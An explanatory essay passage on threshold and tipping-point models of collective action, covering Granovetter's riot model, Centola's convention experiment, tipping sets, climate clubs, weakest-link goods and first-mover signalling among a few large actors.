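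Granovetter also drew crowds of 100 at random from a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 percent is equally common. About 37 percent of these crowds contain nobody who will start a riot. Another 14 percent contain one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1 percent to join them. About half the crowds therefore end with one rioter or none, while others from the same city may grow into large riots.

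In another example, the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As they spread out, the final number of rioters rises slowly to about six and then jumps to nearly 100. Granovetter could explain the jump mathematically but saw no sociological reason for it. Oliver recalculated the example and traced the jump to people with a threshold of zero. A wider spread creates more of them, and the jump comes when there are just enough to bring in the people with the next-lowest thresholds.

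One person can matter just as much in a smaller group. *Schelling Games, Kuran Dominos and Electoral Coalitions* (Kaminski, 2015) describes a society of ten with one dissident, who will protest even if nobody else does, and one dictator, who will never join a revolution against himself. Nobody has a threshold of 1, so the dissident protests alone. If one member's threshold falls from 2 to 1, everyone but the dictator joins. If instead the six members with thresholds from 3 to 8 all drop to 2, the dissident still protests alone. The average threshold falls further in the second case, so an observer who measured only the average would expect the revolution there.

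### Where the figure of 25 percent comes from

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested whether a small, determined minority can overturn an established convention. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, group members met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and typed a name for it. Both gained 10 cents if the names matched and lost 10 cents if they didn't. Every group soon settled on one name.

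Confederates of the researchers then began typing a different name and kept using it. In five groups, confederates made up 21 percent of the members or less, and by the final round an average of 6 percent of the other members were using the new name. In the other five groups, confederates made up 25 to 31 percent, and at least 72 percent of the other members adopted the new name. One of the groups where the new name failed had just one fewer confederate than its successful counterpart.

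Centola and colleagues use "critical mass" to mean a large enough minority, whereas Oliver and Marwell's theory uses it for rich or highly interested contributors. Centola's confederates were persistent but had no more money or influence than anyone else.

Persistence works in this setting because people judge what is normal from a small sample. In the model that Centola and colleagues fitted to the results, a person uses whichever name was most common in about their last 12 encounters. If a quarter of partners use the new name, it will be in the majority in about 1.4 percent of runs of 12 encounters, compared with about 0.5 percent if 21 percent of partners use it. Someone who has such a run switches for a while, which makes the new name slightly more common for everyone else. Above a certain share of confederates, people switch to the new name faster than they switch back.

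The share a minority needs to change a convention therefore depends on how much people remember and what they prefer. In simulations by Centola and colleagues (*Supplementary Materials for Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, 2018), the minority must exceed 10 percent even if people remember only four encounters, and must reach 40 percent if they remember 100. If people like the new name twice as much as the old one, less than 10 percent is enough. Centola and colleagues did not expect the threshold to be 25 percent in every case.

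Later work supports their caution. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, cite estimates of the required share ranging from 0.3 percent, for some changes in language and society, to 40 percent. They also ran a similar naming game with large language model agents. The committed group needed ranged from 2 percent, a single agent among 48, to 67 percent, depending on the model and the name. With one model, the agents abandoned the less favoured of two names without any committed group. Iacopini, Petri and colleagues (2021), in *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention*, found that the required share also depends in a complex way on how many people interact at once. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) reports similar effects from who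 is connected to whom and how much people move around.

Two features of Centola's experiment matter more for small groups than the exact tipping threshold. First, participants could not identify their partner in each round. If they had recognized the confederates, they could have typed the new name with them and the old name with everyone else, and the old name would probably have survived. Second, participants had no collective good to free ride on. Each wanted only to match the next partner, whereas a firm that sees its competitors cut their output may want to raise its own.

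### What a prediction from percentages assumes

A model can predict how many people will act from the distribution of thresholds alone if five premises roughly hold:

1. There are many actors.
2. Each is small compared with the whole group.
3. Actors respond to how many others have acted, whoever they are.
4. Thresholds stay fixed while the process runs, and one actor's threshold reveals little about another's.
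5. Nobody acts in order to influence the rest.

Suppose each actor has a 20 percent chance of being unconditional, meaning that it acts whatever the others do. Otherwise it is conditional and acts once at least half of the others have. In a large population, the share of unconditional actors will be close to 20 percent. Among 1,000 actors, it falls between 17.5 and 22.5 percent about 95 percent of the time. This is far below half, so no conditional actor joins and participation stays at about 20 percent.

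In a group of five, a conditional actor needs only two others to act, and chance decides whether there are two.

| Unconditional actors among the five | Probability | Actors who finally act |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 0 |
| One | 41% | 1 |
| Two or more | 26% | 5 |

In a group of five, the large-population prediction of 20 percent means that one actor joins. This is the most likely result, but it occurs less than half the time. The average is about 1.7 actors, which is impossible in any single group. The chance that everyone joins falls quickly as the group grows, to about 3 percent with ten actors and 0.3 percent with twenty.

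These examples assume that actors follow their thresholds exactly. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, let people occasionally act too early or hold back too long. This made the result easier to predict in large groups, because someone who acted early by chance could fill a gap between thresholds that would otherwise have stopped the process. In their simulations, where thresholds averaged a quarter of the group, everyone in groups of 1,000 joined within ten steps. In groups of ten, participation still varied widely after 100 steps, with a standard deviation of 21 percentage points, compared with 27 when nobody acted by chance. Small groups have wider gaps between thresholds and fewer people who might fill them. Macy and Evtushenko conclude that leaders of small groups need to make sure everyone shows up, especially the instigators.

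### One actor with half the capacity

Suppose one of the five actors, A, holds half of the group's capacity, and B, C, D and E hold 12.5 percent each. Each of the five still has a 20 percent chance of joining unconditionally. The rest wait until actors with half of all capacity have joined.

If A is unconditional, it supplies that half at once and the rest follow. If A is conditional, it will join only if all four of the others are unconditional, which has a probability of 0.2⁴, or 0.16 percent. The probability that everyone joins is therefore

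0.2 + 0.8 × 0.0016 = 0.2013

or 20.1 percent, which is almost exactly the chance that A moves without waiting for anyone. In another 47 percent of cases, one, two or three of the smaller actors move and A does not follow. In the remaining 33 percent, nobody moves.

Information about A is far more useful than information about anyone else. Learning that B is unconditional raises an observer's estimate of the chance of full participation from 20.1 to 20.6 percent, while learning the same about A raises it to 100 percent. A survey that reported the average intention of all five actors would hide A's answer, which matters most.

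This result differs from the 26 percent in the previous example partly because of the large actor and partly because the rule changed from half of the others to half of the whole group. In a crowd of 1,000 the two rules are practically the same, because one person's share is negligible. Among five equal actors, the first rule requires two actors and the second requires three. The table gives the chance that all five join under each rule, with shares measured by capacity.

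| Group | Conditional actors wait for half of the others | Conditional actors wait for half of the whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Five equal actors | 26% | 6% |
| A with half the capacity, four others with 12.5% each | 34% | 20% |

Under either rule, giving A half the capacity makes full participation more likely, because a single decision can now have the effect of several. A large population of small actors would stop at about 20 percent in all four cases, so the choice of rule would not matter there. Anyone applying a threshold model to five actors, however, would need to know which rule they follow.

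### Actors who know each other

Granovetter saw that people may pay more attention to some members of a crowd than to others. Suppose someone has a threshold of 50 percent, and 48 of the 100 people in a crowd are rioting. That person stays out if they are all strangers. But if 20 of the 100 are friends, 15 of the friends are rioting, and each friend counts as two strangers, the person perceives 63 rioters in a crowd of 120, or 52.5 percent, and joins. In his simulations, such friendships could easily stop the riot of 100, and the most common result was a single rioter.

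Among five actors, these differences can make one first mover more effective than three. Suppose A acts if and only if its closest rival, B, does, while the others still wait until actors with half of all capacity have acted. If B, with 12.5 percent of capacity, acts first, A follows, and C, D and E then join. If C, D and E act first, they supply 37.5 percent of capacity, but nobody joins them, because A responds only to B and B is waiting for half.

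A few large actors are also likely to be influenced by the same things. Firms in one industry deal with the same regulators, suppliers and investors. Suppose a new law has an even chance of passing. If it passes, each actor has a 40 percent chance of being unconditional, and if it fails, no actor is unconditional. Each actor's overall chance is still 20 percent. But a large population would now end at 40 percent or at zero rather than 20, because adding more actors doesn't average out a cause that affects them all. With five equal actors who each wait for half of the others, the chance that everyone joins rises from 26 to 33 percent.

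Thresholds may also change during the process. Granovetter assumed only that they often stay the same long enough for the crowd to settle. That is plausible for a riot that lasts an evening, but firms and governments may negotiate for years. One large actor can also change the others' thresholds by acting. If A orders so much new equipment that the price falls, the others may be willing to buy sooner than they would have after an order from B.

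For some collective goods, a single threshold doesn't describe what an actor wants. Granovetter's model requires that once enough others have joined for a person to want to join, further participation never makes that person want to leave. He mentioned a diner who avoids both empty restaurants and those so crowded that the wait is unbearable. Similarly, in the earlier example of a vote that needs 13 of 25 members, a member wants to vote only if exactly 12 others will. Granovetter noted that with preferences like these, the number of participants may never stabilize. Actors who would help to provide a good but would rather leave it to others often have such preferences.

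The assumption that nobody tries to influence the rest may be the least realistic for a small group. Granovetter's rioters know how many people have acted, but each considers only whether to join at that moment. In the altered crowd, where the riot stops at one person, either of the two people with a threshold of 2 could set off the rest of the riot by joining after one person has acted instead of two. Someone who wanted the riot and knew the others' thresholds would join early.

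This kind of foresight can raise the chance that everyone joins from 26 to 67 percent among five equal actors who each wait for half of the others. In 41 percent of cases, one actor moves and the other four wait for a second. Any of the four could bring in the other three by moving, so one of them has a reason to move if they realize this and prefer full participation. In the 33 percent of cases where nobody moves unconditionally, two actors would have to move together, which they might arrange in one phone call. In a population of a million that had stopped at 20 percent, another 300,000 people would have to move together.

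Actors who look ahead may also hold out, as in the earlier bargaining examples, and exaggerate their thresholds to win a concession. The threshold an observer records may then be a bargaining position, which will change once someone makes a better offer.

### What threshold models can still explain

Threshold models can still be useful when the actors are few. Granovetter thought they might help with small groups, although he saw the greatest promise in situations with many actors. He also built his main example to show that replacing one person can change the whole outcome. If an analyst knows each of five actors' thresholds and whom each one watches, the step-by-step method works for them too.

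Threshold models simplify the study of crowds. If 100 people each have two choices, there are more than 10³⁰ possible combinations, and a full game would need payoffs for every one. Granovetter replaced those payoffs with 100 thresholds. Five actors have only 32 combinations, so it is feasible to consider what each actor gains or loses from every one. Thresholds leave that information out. In Granovetter's example of a group of delinquent boys, most did not particularly want to break the law, but each joined in once others had, for fear of losing face. Their low thresholds don't show that most of them would have preferred that nobody steal a car.

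Mass models also remain useful for the people behind each large actor, such as a firm's staff and customers or an elected government's voters, who may number in the thousands or millions. These models address questions such as whether a staff petition will spread or a boycott will take hold. Granovetter reports an early test by David Dozier, who studied when women in 23 Korean villages adopted family planning. Dozier used data from 18 villages to estimate how women's thresholds depended on their characteristics, then predicted the outcome in the other five. When the characteristics explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, the model predicted far better than standard methods, but below that level it did worse. Granovetter warned that some of the characteristics could not have been measured in advance.

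A mass movement inside one organization can affect the wider group only through that organization's decision. In the example where A holds half the capacity and the others wait for half of the whole group, suppose a successful staff campaign raises one actor's chance of joining unconditionally from 20 to 60 percent. At A, this raises the chance that all five join from 20.1 to 60.1 percent, while at B it raises that chance only to 20.4 percent. A threshold model may explain why either campaign spread among the staff, but it won't show this difference unless it represents each of the five employers individually and accounts for their unequal sizes.

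Cascades can occur in groups of any size. A's decision can bring in four others within a week, which may look from outside like a sudden shift in opinion across the industry. Inferring from this that all five had wanted the change equally is a mistake, as was calling Granovetter's first crowd radicals.

Small groups, like large populations, can also have several equilibria. If each of five equal actors will act only if others do, then nobody acting and everybody acting are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt. A group that has done nothing for years may therefore be close to full participation, and its inaction is weak evidence that its members oppose the change.

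A critical percentage transfers poorly to a small group. In a group of five equal actors, one actor is 20 percent and two are 40, so no number of actors corresponds to 25 percent. If the actors are unequal, the number who act can also mislead. When A has half the group's capacity and the others wait until half the total capacity is committed, A alone is enough, but three of the others are not. Measuring capacity instead of counting actors works in this example only because every conditional actor follows the same rule. It fails if A's choice depends only on B's. The analyst then has to find a tipping set, meaning particular actors whose change of choice makes it worthwhile for all the others to change too.

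Some political scientists have nevertheless looked for a critical percentage among states, and observed that new international norms rarely spread quickly before about a third of states have adopted them. Roughly that share supported a ban on anti-personnel landmines by May 1997, and more than 120 states signed a treaty that December. But they also stressed that some states matter more than others, because a norm achieves little without them. A state that neither made nor used landmines gave up nothing by supporting the ban. France and Britain, which both produced them, came out in favour of the treaty in mid-1997, and their support may have helped to bring in others, though each counted as only one more state.

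## Which actors can bring the others along and which can stop them

An actor can affect whether a collective good is provided through more than its own contribution. If it joins, others may find it worthwhile to join too, and if it refuses, the rest may be unable to provide the good without it. An actor may have one of these powers without the other.

### Tipping sets

Heal and Kunreuther (2010) studied games in which each actor either joins or stays out, and nobody wants to join first. A set of actors is a tipping set if, once all its members commit to joining, the only equilibrium left is for everyone else to join too.

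A tipping set can bring the others along only if the actors' choices reinforce each other. Heal and Kunreuther require each actor's gain from joining (what it gets by joining minus what it gets by staying out) to rise whenever another actor joins, a condition economists call increasing differences. The ten factories on Schelling's lake don't meet it, because installing a filter always leaves a factory 3 worse off than not installing one, however many others install theirs. Any three of them form a minimal coalition, which gains even if nobody follows, but no set of them can tip the rest. A tipping set does lead the others to join, although its members might lose if nobody followed.

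In one of Heal and Kunreuther's examples, each of ten agents gets 4 by staying out. An agent that joins gets 1 for every other agent that has joined. Joining alone yields nothing, so nobody starts. Once five have joined, each of the rest would get at least 5 by joining, so any five agents form a tipping set. If staying out gave only 0.5, any single agent could tip the rest. The first to join still gets nothing until the others respond, so moving first makes sense only if the agents will keep playing long enough to make up the loss, or if someone compensates the first mover.

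Actors may also differ in how much they affect the others. Suppose each of five actors would lose 3.5 by joining alone. When A joins, everyone else's gain from joining rises by 5, but when B, C, D or E joins, it rises by only 1. A is a tipping set by itself. Without A, a tipping set needs all four of the others. Heal and Kunreuther conclude that the smallest tipping set consists of the actors with the largest effects on the rest, provided each actor affects all the others equally.

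### The agent who is hardest to persuade

However, another of their examples shows that other things matter besides influence. As before, there are ten agents, and one who joins gets 1 for each other agent who has joined. But agent *i* now gets 0.91 times *i* by staying out, so agent one gets 0.91 and agent ten gets 9.1. The table compares these payoffs with those in a version that uses 0.89 instead.

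| Agent | Payoff outside, with 0.91 | Others who must join first | Payoff outside, with 0.89 | Others who must join first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.91 | 1 | 0.89 | 1 |
| Two | 1.82 | 2 | 1.78 | 2 |
| Eight | 7.28 | 8 | 7.12 | 8 |
| Nine | 8.19 | 9 | 8.01 | 9 |
| Ten | 9.10 | 10, which is impossible | 8.90 | 9 |

With 0.91, suppose agent ten joins. Agent one can get 1 by joining instead of 0.91, so it joins. Agent two can then get 2 instead of 1.82, and the chain continues up to agent nine, who gets 9 instead of 8.19. No other agent can bring in everyone. If agent nine committed first, agents one to eight would follow, but agent ten would stay out.

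The only equilibrium of this game is the one in which nobody joins, although Heal and Kunreuther describe a second in which everybody does. Once everyone has joined, agent ten gets 9 but could get 9.1 by leaving. If it leaves, agent nine gets 8 but could get 8.19 by leaving, so it leaves too, and the rest follow down to agent one. To keep all ten in, someone has to pay agent ten at least 0.1. The other nine can easily afford this, because full membership is worth 40.05 more to them in total than having nobody join, but they would have to agree on who pays.

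The 2010 article and Heal and Kunreuther (2011), in *Tipping Climate Negotiations*, both use 0.91 and count full membership as an equilibrium. The 2010 article also notes that agent ten is better off when nobody joins, which implies that it would leave, since it gets 9.1 outside the group, whatever the others do. Heal and Kunreuther call agent ten "a dictator", in a certain sense, because it can tip the group in either direction. With these payoffs, though, it has no reason to bring the others in unless they pay it.

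With 0.89, agent ten would get only 8.9 outside and gets 9 as a member, so it stays willingly and full membership is an equilibrium. Agent nine can now also bring in all the others. If it joins, agents one to eight follow in turn, and then agent ten joins too. Agent eight can't do this, because although agents one to seven would follow it, agent nine would get 8 by joining and 8.01 by staying out, so membership would stop at eight.

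Agents nine and ten can tip the group because they are the most reluctant to join. They have no more influence than the others, since every agent who joins adds the same amount to the others' payoffs. The agents who are easier to persuade will follow these two, but could not have brought them in. Anyone looking for a tipping set therefore has to consider how hard each actor is to win over as well as how much it affects the rest.

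Full membership is also easier to undo than to bring about. With 0.89, only agents nine and ten can tip the group into joining, but any of the ten can break it up by leaving. Even if only agent one leaves, agent ten no longer has the nine partners it needs, so it leaves too. Agent nine follows, and then everyone else.

### Unleaded petrol

Heal and Kunreuther's best example of tipping is the switch from leaded to unleaded petrol. It involved three fixed costs: finding another additive, adapting refineries and modifying car engines. The United States moved first, finding the additive and working out how to change the engines. Japanese and European carmakers sold many cars in America, so they had to start making engines for unleaded petrol at once. Other countries then had only their refineries to adapt.

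Something similar happened within Europe, where Germany switched to unleaded petrol before Italy. Many Germans drove to Italy on holiday, so Italian refineries and filling stations began supplying unleaded petrol several years before Italy formally adopted it. By then, adoption probably cost Italy very little.

The American decision clearly lowered the cost of following for other countries, but how much this contributed to the worldwide switch is less clear. Heal and Kunreuther acknowledge that no formal study had measured the cost to Italy. Lead from exhaust fumes also mostly harms people who live near the traffic, so a country that bans leaded petrol gets most of the health benefit itself and may need little encouragement. Heal and Kunreuther also interpret the phaseout of CFCs as a case of others following a first mover, in this case DuPont.

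### Could a climate treaty tip?

Heal and Kunreuther write a country's gain from joining a climate treaty as

(benefit if it joins − benefit if it stays out) − (cost if it joins − cost if it stays out)

Increasing differences require this gain to rise as other countries join. Heal and Kunreuther concede that the first bracket doesn't help, because when another country joins, the lower emissions benefit members and outsiders equally. The bracket could even shrink if the earliest cuts prevent the worst damage and later ones matter less.

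Any reinforcement must therefore come from the costs. Heal and Kunreuther argue that joining becomes cheaper as membership grows, because members share the cost of developing clean technology and fewer of their competitors can use cheap fossil fuels. Staying out may become more expensive, particularly if members charge a tariff on imports from countries that don't price carbon.

Suppose each of six countries gains 3 from its own cuts, and joining the treaty costs 10. Each member shares technology that lowers this cost by 2, and its tariff costs each outsider 1. The table shows how much a country gains by joining.

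| Others who have joined | No reinforcement | Shared technology | Tariff | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | −7 | −7 | −7 |
| 1 | −7 | −5 | −6 | −4 |
| 2 | −7 | −3 | −5 | −1 |
| 3 | −7 | −1 | −4 | 2 |
| 4 | −7 | 1 | −3 | 5 |
| 5 | −7 | 3 | −2 | 8 |

Without reinforcement, no country ever wants to join, and a tariff of this size isn't enough by itself. With shared technology, any four countries can tip the other two into joining. With both the tariff and shared technology, any three can tip the other three. But while only three have joined, each would gain 1 by leaving, so they need to be confident that the rest will follow. Once all six have joined, each would lose 8 by leaving.

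The European Union had already adopted climate policies and urged other countries to do the same. Heal and Kunreuther inferred from the lack of response that the EU could be at most part of a tipping set, and thought it might form one with China. European subsidies and Chinese factories had helped cut the price of solar panels from $8 per watt to under $2 in two years. The two could also credibly threaten to tax imports. And if China limited its own emissions, other countries would worry less about heavy industry moving there.

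The EU's experience may also show the disadvantage of going first. Tavoni and İriş suggest in *Tipping and Reference Points in Climate Change Games* that until the 2014 UN talks in Lima, the EU may have been in the worst position in a prisoner's dilemma, cutting emissions while other large economies refused to match it. They also warn that trade sanctions might be hard to use because the targets could retaliate and start a trade war. In the six-country example, retaliation would make joining more expensive and could cancel the effect of the tariff.

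### What has happened to climate clubs

A climate club is a group of countries that commit to stronger climate policies than the rest of the world, sometimes with penalties for outsiders. Global Tipping Points' *International climate governance and the diffusion of political change* (2023) describes such clubs as potential tipping sets. It gives three reasons why cooperation on climate may spread: cutting emissions can bring private benefits, some countries care more about the climate than others, and earlier efforts make later ones cheaper or more valuable. The first two reasons explain why some countries will act first, but only the third explains why others would follow.

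So far, the clubs have imposed few costs on outsiders. Germany led the creation of the Climate Club, which issued principles in September 2025 on the movement of polluting industries to other countries. According to Argus Media's *Climate Club initiative launches 'voluntary principles'* (2025), the principles encourage transparent emissions reporting and recognize each government's right to set its own climate policy.

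The EU went further by itself in January 2026, when it began charging importers for the emissions from making certain goods. The Global Climate Policy Project's *Putting Climate Coalitions into Practice* (2026) calls this the first policy of its kind. Exporting countries now have a reason to price carbon themselves and ask the EU to recognize their prices. Australia, Thailand, Turkey and the United Kingdom are considering similar border charges. IISD, a sustainable development institute, reports that the European Commission has also proposed extending the charge to another 180 products that contain a lot of steel or aluminium.

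The charge has also caused resentment. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, list it among developing countries' grievances at the UN climate talks in Turkey in November 2026. They wrote for the Third World Network, which is highly critical of the EU's position.

Brazil, China and the European Commission launched a larger coalition, the Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets, in May 2026. By November it had 13 members and 34 observers, Zhang and Wang (2026) report in *碳排放权交易市场开放联盟通过《COP31宣言》* for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Indonesia and South Korea had just joined. The members plan to work together on carbon market design, on measuring and verifying emissions, and on offsets, which let a polluter pay for cuts elsewhere.

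This growth is weak evidence of tipping, because joining the Open Coalition on Compliance Carbon Markets requires little sacrifice. Any government with a nationwide carbon market or carbon tax may join. The coalition describes itself as voluntary, and its members have not agreed on a minimum carbon price or a common charge on imports.

The Global Climate Policy Project, a joint initiative of Harvard and MIT, modelled a more demanding agreement, with minimum carbon prices and border charges for steel, aluminium, cement and fertilizer in the 17 countries that first endorsed the coalition, plus the EU. It estimated that annual emissions would fall by 557 to 584 million tonnes, which is roughly 1.1 percent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions and about fifteen times the reduction from current policies. The governments have not committed to these policies. The project also took the coalition's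 membership as given, so it did not test whether other countries would follow.

An agreement might be easier than it looks, one of the project's findings suggests. The official carbon prices for steelmakers in the EU and China differ by $75 a tonne, but after free emission permits and other allowances, what firms pay differs by only about $35.

### Totals, best shots and weakest links

A tipping set works by changing what other actors want. Whether one actor can provide or block a collective good alone depends on how contributions combine. Hirshleifer (1983) distinguished three cases in *From weakest-link to best-shot*. With the usual kind of collective good, only the total matters. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, as when several laboratories look for a vaccine and one success is enough for everyone. With a weakest-link good, only the smallest contribution counts.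 If landowners each build a section of a sea wall around their island, the wall protects them only as well as its lowest section.

If three actors contribute 2, 5 and 9, the group gets 16 of a good that depends on the total, 9 of a best-shot good, which depends on the largest contribution, and 2 of a weakest-link good, which depends on the smallest.

| What determines the amount of the good | Who can carry it alone | Who can block it alone |
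|---|---|---|
| Total of all contributions | An actor able and willing to pay the full cost | An actor without whom the others cannot pay the full cost |
| Largest contribution | Any actor able and willing to make the necessary effort | Nobody, unless only one actor can make the effort |
| Smallest contribution | Nobody | Everybody |

Hirshleifer found that groups come closest to the best amount with weakest-link goods, even though anyone can block them. Groups do less well with goods that depend on the total, and worst with best-shot goods. A landowner who builds a low section loses protection too, so he has little reason to leave the work to the neighbours. With a best-shot good, one actor's success makes everyone else's effort unnecessary, so each would like another to provide it. Harrison and Hirshleifer, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*,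 found the same pattern in experiments where players contributed in turn.

The actor who wants the least sets the limit on a weakest-link good. Suppose one landowner wants a wall 3 metres high, and another would prefer 5 if the first built that high. Neither gains by building higher than the other, so the wall will be 3 metres at most. In a correction to the article, Hirshleifer (1985) showed that the best height for the two together usually lies between the heights they prefer, so the second landowner may gain by paying the first to build higher.

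With weakest-link goods, the smallest tipping set also has to include everyone but one. If ten landowners each either build their section or leave a gap, a section is useless until the other nine are complete. Eight committed builders cannot tip the last two, because each of those two would still waste money by building if the other didn't.

Many goods fall between these types. Hirshleifer described some in which smaller contributions count for more. If three actors contribute 2, 5 and 9, for example, the smallest contribution might count in full, the next at half and the largest at a quarter, for a total of 6.75. An extra unit from the weakest actor then adds four times as much as one from the strongest, but a strong actor can still partly make up for another's weakness.

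### Blocking by refusing to pay

When only the total matters, comparing interests with the cost shows who can carry or block a good. In both of the earlier five-actor examples, the good costs 10. If it is worth 12 to A, 4 to B, 2 to C and 1 each to D and E, A can carry it alone. A is also the only actor who can block it, because the good is worth only 8 to the other four together.

A set of actors can carry the good if it is worth more than 10 to them in total, and can block it if it is worth 10 or less in total to everyone else. If the good is worth 8, 5, 4, 2 and 1 to A, B, C, D and E, A can neither carry nor block it alone, because it is worth only 8 to A and is worth 11 to B, C and D together. But A and another actor may be able to block it together when neither could alone.

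| Set | Worth to the set | Worth to the rest | Can carry? | Can block? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 12 | No | No |
| A and B | 13 | 7 | Yes | Yes |
| A and D | 10 | 10 | No | Yes |
| A and E | 9 | 11 | No | No |
| B, C and D | 11 | 9 | Yes | Yes |
| B, C and E | 10 | 10 | No | Yes |

D can therefore decide whether A's refusal matters, even though the good is worth only 2 to D. If D also refuses, B, C and E would only break even. A and D cannot gain without the other three either, so if the five split this way, each side can block the good.

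A good is easier to block when it costs more relative to its value. If the cost rises to 15, either A or B can block the good alone, since even without B the other four would only break even. If the cost falls to 5, A can provide the good alone, and blocking it takes at least three actors.

Everyone in these examples wants the good, so actors who block it also hurt themselves, and a threat to block it may be a bluff. But an actor who would be worse off with the good has no reason to give in.

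### Blocking under the rules

A group's decision rules may also let some actors block an agreement, even if the others could carry out the policy without them. The UN climate talks decide by consensus, and Heal and Kunreuther point out that this allows large oil and coal producers to block an agreement by withholding their assent.

Those who want stronger action can use the same power. At the talks in Turkey in November 2026, the hosts proposed an overall pact that made no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels. The EU, the UK and several countries especially vulnerable to climate change rejected it, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Chatterjee and Kung report that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its shortcomings. Despite the lack of consensus, about 80 countries cooperated outside the negotiations, adopting a target of getting 35 percent of the energy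 they use from electricity by 2035.

When the main purpose of an agreement is to set a common rule, the other members may find it harder to work around those who block it. In 2025, members of the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, agreed on a carbon-pricing system for ships. A group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia then blocked its formal launch (Carbon Brief, *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations*, 2026). In December 2026, delegates approved a weaker text but again postponed a decision on adopting it.

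According to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026), most countries supported the core of the system, but a handful prevented progress, so counting supporters would have predicted the result poorly. The United States and Saudi Arabia are large oil producers that strongly oppose a mandatory carbon price, which made their refusal credible. MarineLink's *IMO Talks End Without Decision on Shipping Carbon Price* (2026) reports that the system cannot now start before 2029.

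### Leakage

Outsiders can also undo some of what a coalition achieves. Suppose its members cut their output of a polluting product by 60. The price rises, and outsiders respond by producing 40 more, so the net cut is 20. Economists call this leakage, and here it offsets two thirds of the coalition's cut.

Leakage can make a worthwhile coalition unprofitable. If each unit the members give up costs them 1, and each unit of net reduction is worth 2 to them, a cut of 60 without leakage brings them 120 at a cost of 60. If leakage shrinks the net cut to 20, they get only 40 for the same cost and lose 20. A unit of net reduction would then have to be worth more than 3 for the coalition to gain.

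An outsider that can add 60 to its output can cancel the entire cut, which makes it a blocking actor even if it has never made the product before. When a collective good depends on restraint, an actor's ability to expand can therefore matter more than its current size.

Such an actor may be worth recruiting even if it makes no cuts. Suppose one outsider would account for 30 of the additional 40. If it joins and keeps its output steady while the other outsiders still add 10, the net cut rises from 20 to 50. This is one reason Heal and Kunreuther thought China could be so important to a climate treaty.

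They also treat leakage as a source of reinforcement, because a country that joins loses less business when fewer of its competitors remain outside. But leakage can have the opposite effect if a larger coalition makes staying out more profitable. Suppose a firm sells 10 units as an outsider and would sell 6 as a member. If each new member raises the price by 1, the firm earns 10 more outside but would earn only 6 more inside. Its gain from joining therefore falls by 4 each time, and the game no longer has increasing differences.

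A border charge can restore them if it costs the outsider over 4 more each time another member joins. But the charge applies only to goods sold to the coalition, and outsiders can still sell to each other, so its effect depends on how much of the market the coalition controls.

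## Expectations and forecasts when one actor is large

An actor deciding whether to join others usually has to guess what they will do. In a crowd of marchers, one person's guess about the turnout barely affects it. Among a few actors, a guess can help bring about what it predicts, because each actor bases its choice on its guess and is also a large part of the turnout. If a large actor moves first where the others can see it, they may not need to guess what it will do.

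### A forecast that fulfils itself

Suppose two firms, A and B, each decide whether to hold back a risky product. The table lists A's payoff first.

| | B restrains | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 4, 4 | −6, 2 |
| A carries on | 2, −6 | 0, 0 |

This is another stag hunt. If a firm thinks the other will restrain itself with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* − 6(1 − *p*) and carrying on is worth 2*p*, so the firm should restrain itself only if *p* is at least 75 percent.

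Suppose both firms trust the same industry analyst. If the analyst puts each firm's chance of restraint at 80 percent, both show restraint. If the analyst says 70 percent, neither does, although nothing else about the firms has changed. An analyst could therefore have a perfect record by always predicting that both would show restraint, or by always predicting that neither would.

If A restrains first, publicly and irreversibly, B no longer needs to forecast what A will do. B gets 4 by restraining and 2 by carrying on, so it restrains. A only needs to know B's payoffs. If A is unsure of them and expects both firms to carry on unless it acts, it should go first when it thinks B is at least 60 percent likely to follow.

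If a firm got 5 instead of 2 for carrying on while the other restrained, the firms would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and neither a forecast nor a first move would help. If A restrained first, B would carry on to get 5 rather than 4, and A would get −6. Someone would have to change the payoffs, perhaps with a penalty for carrying on.

### When an announcement counts as a move

A promise is easier to make than a first move, but it may be less useful. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that promises convey no information in games like the one above, where A wants B to show restraint whatever A intends to do. If B shows restraint, A gets 4 instead of −6 when A does the same, and 2 instead of 0 when it doesn't. A would therefore promise restraint in either case.

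Experiments have given conflicting answers. In Charness's *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000), one player in each pair sent the other a written message. In stag hunts of the kind Aumann described, both players cooperated 86 percent of the time when the message came before either chose, compared with 13 to 21 percent without messages. Messages helped much less when senders had to choose their action before writing. In a prisoner's dilemma, most senders promised to cooperate, but they kept only about one promise in ten.

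Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found more support for Aumann. Both players sent messages by computer, and both cooperated only 18.5 percent of the time. Even after both had promised to cooperate, players did so less than half the time. Both cooperated 70 percent of the time in a similar game where a player who intended to defect had nothing to gain by misleading the other. Greater risk can't explain why Charness found more cooperation, because one of his games required the same 87.5 percent confidence that the other player would cooperate. The experiments differed in who sent messages and how, and it is unclear which difference mattered.

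Observed behaviour is harder to fake than a message. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* compared messages with information about what the other player had done in an earlier round, and found that past actions worked better in games where promises should not be credible.

A forecaster can treat an announcement as a move to the extent that going back on it would leave the announcer worse off. A chemical or AI company that cancels its equipment orders has changed its own payoffs, but one that only states an intention to hold back might say so whatever it plans to do.

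### One large trader and many small ones

In *Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (2004), Corsetti, Dasgupta and colleagues studied how a single large actor affects the expectations of many small ones. The title refers to George Soros, whose hedge fund many observers credit with triggering the devaluation of the British pound in 1992.

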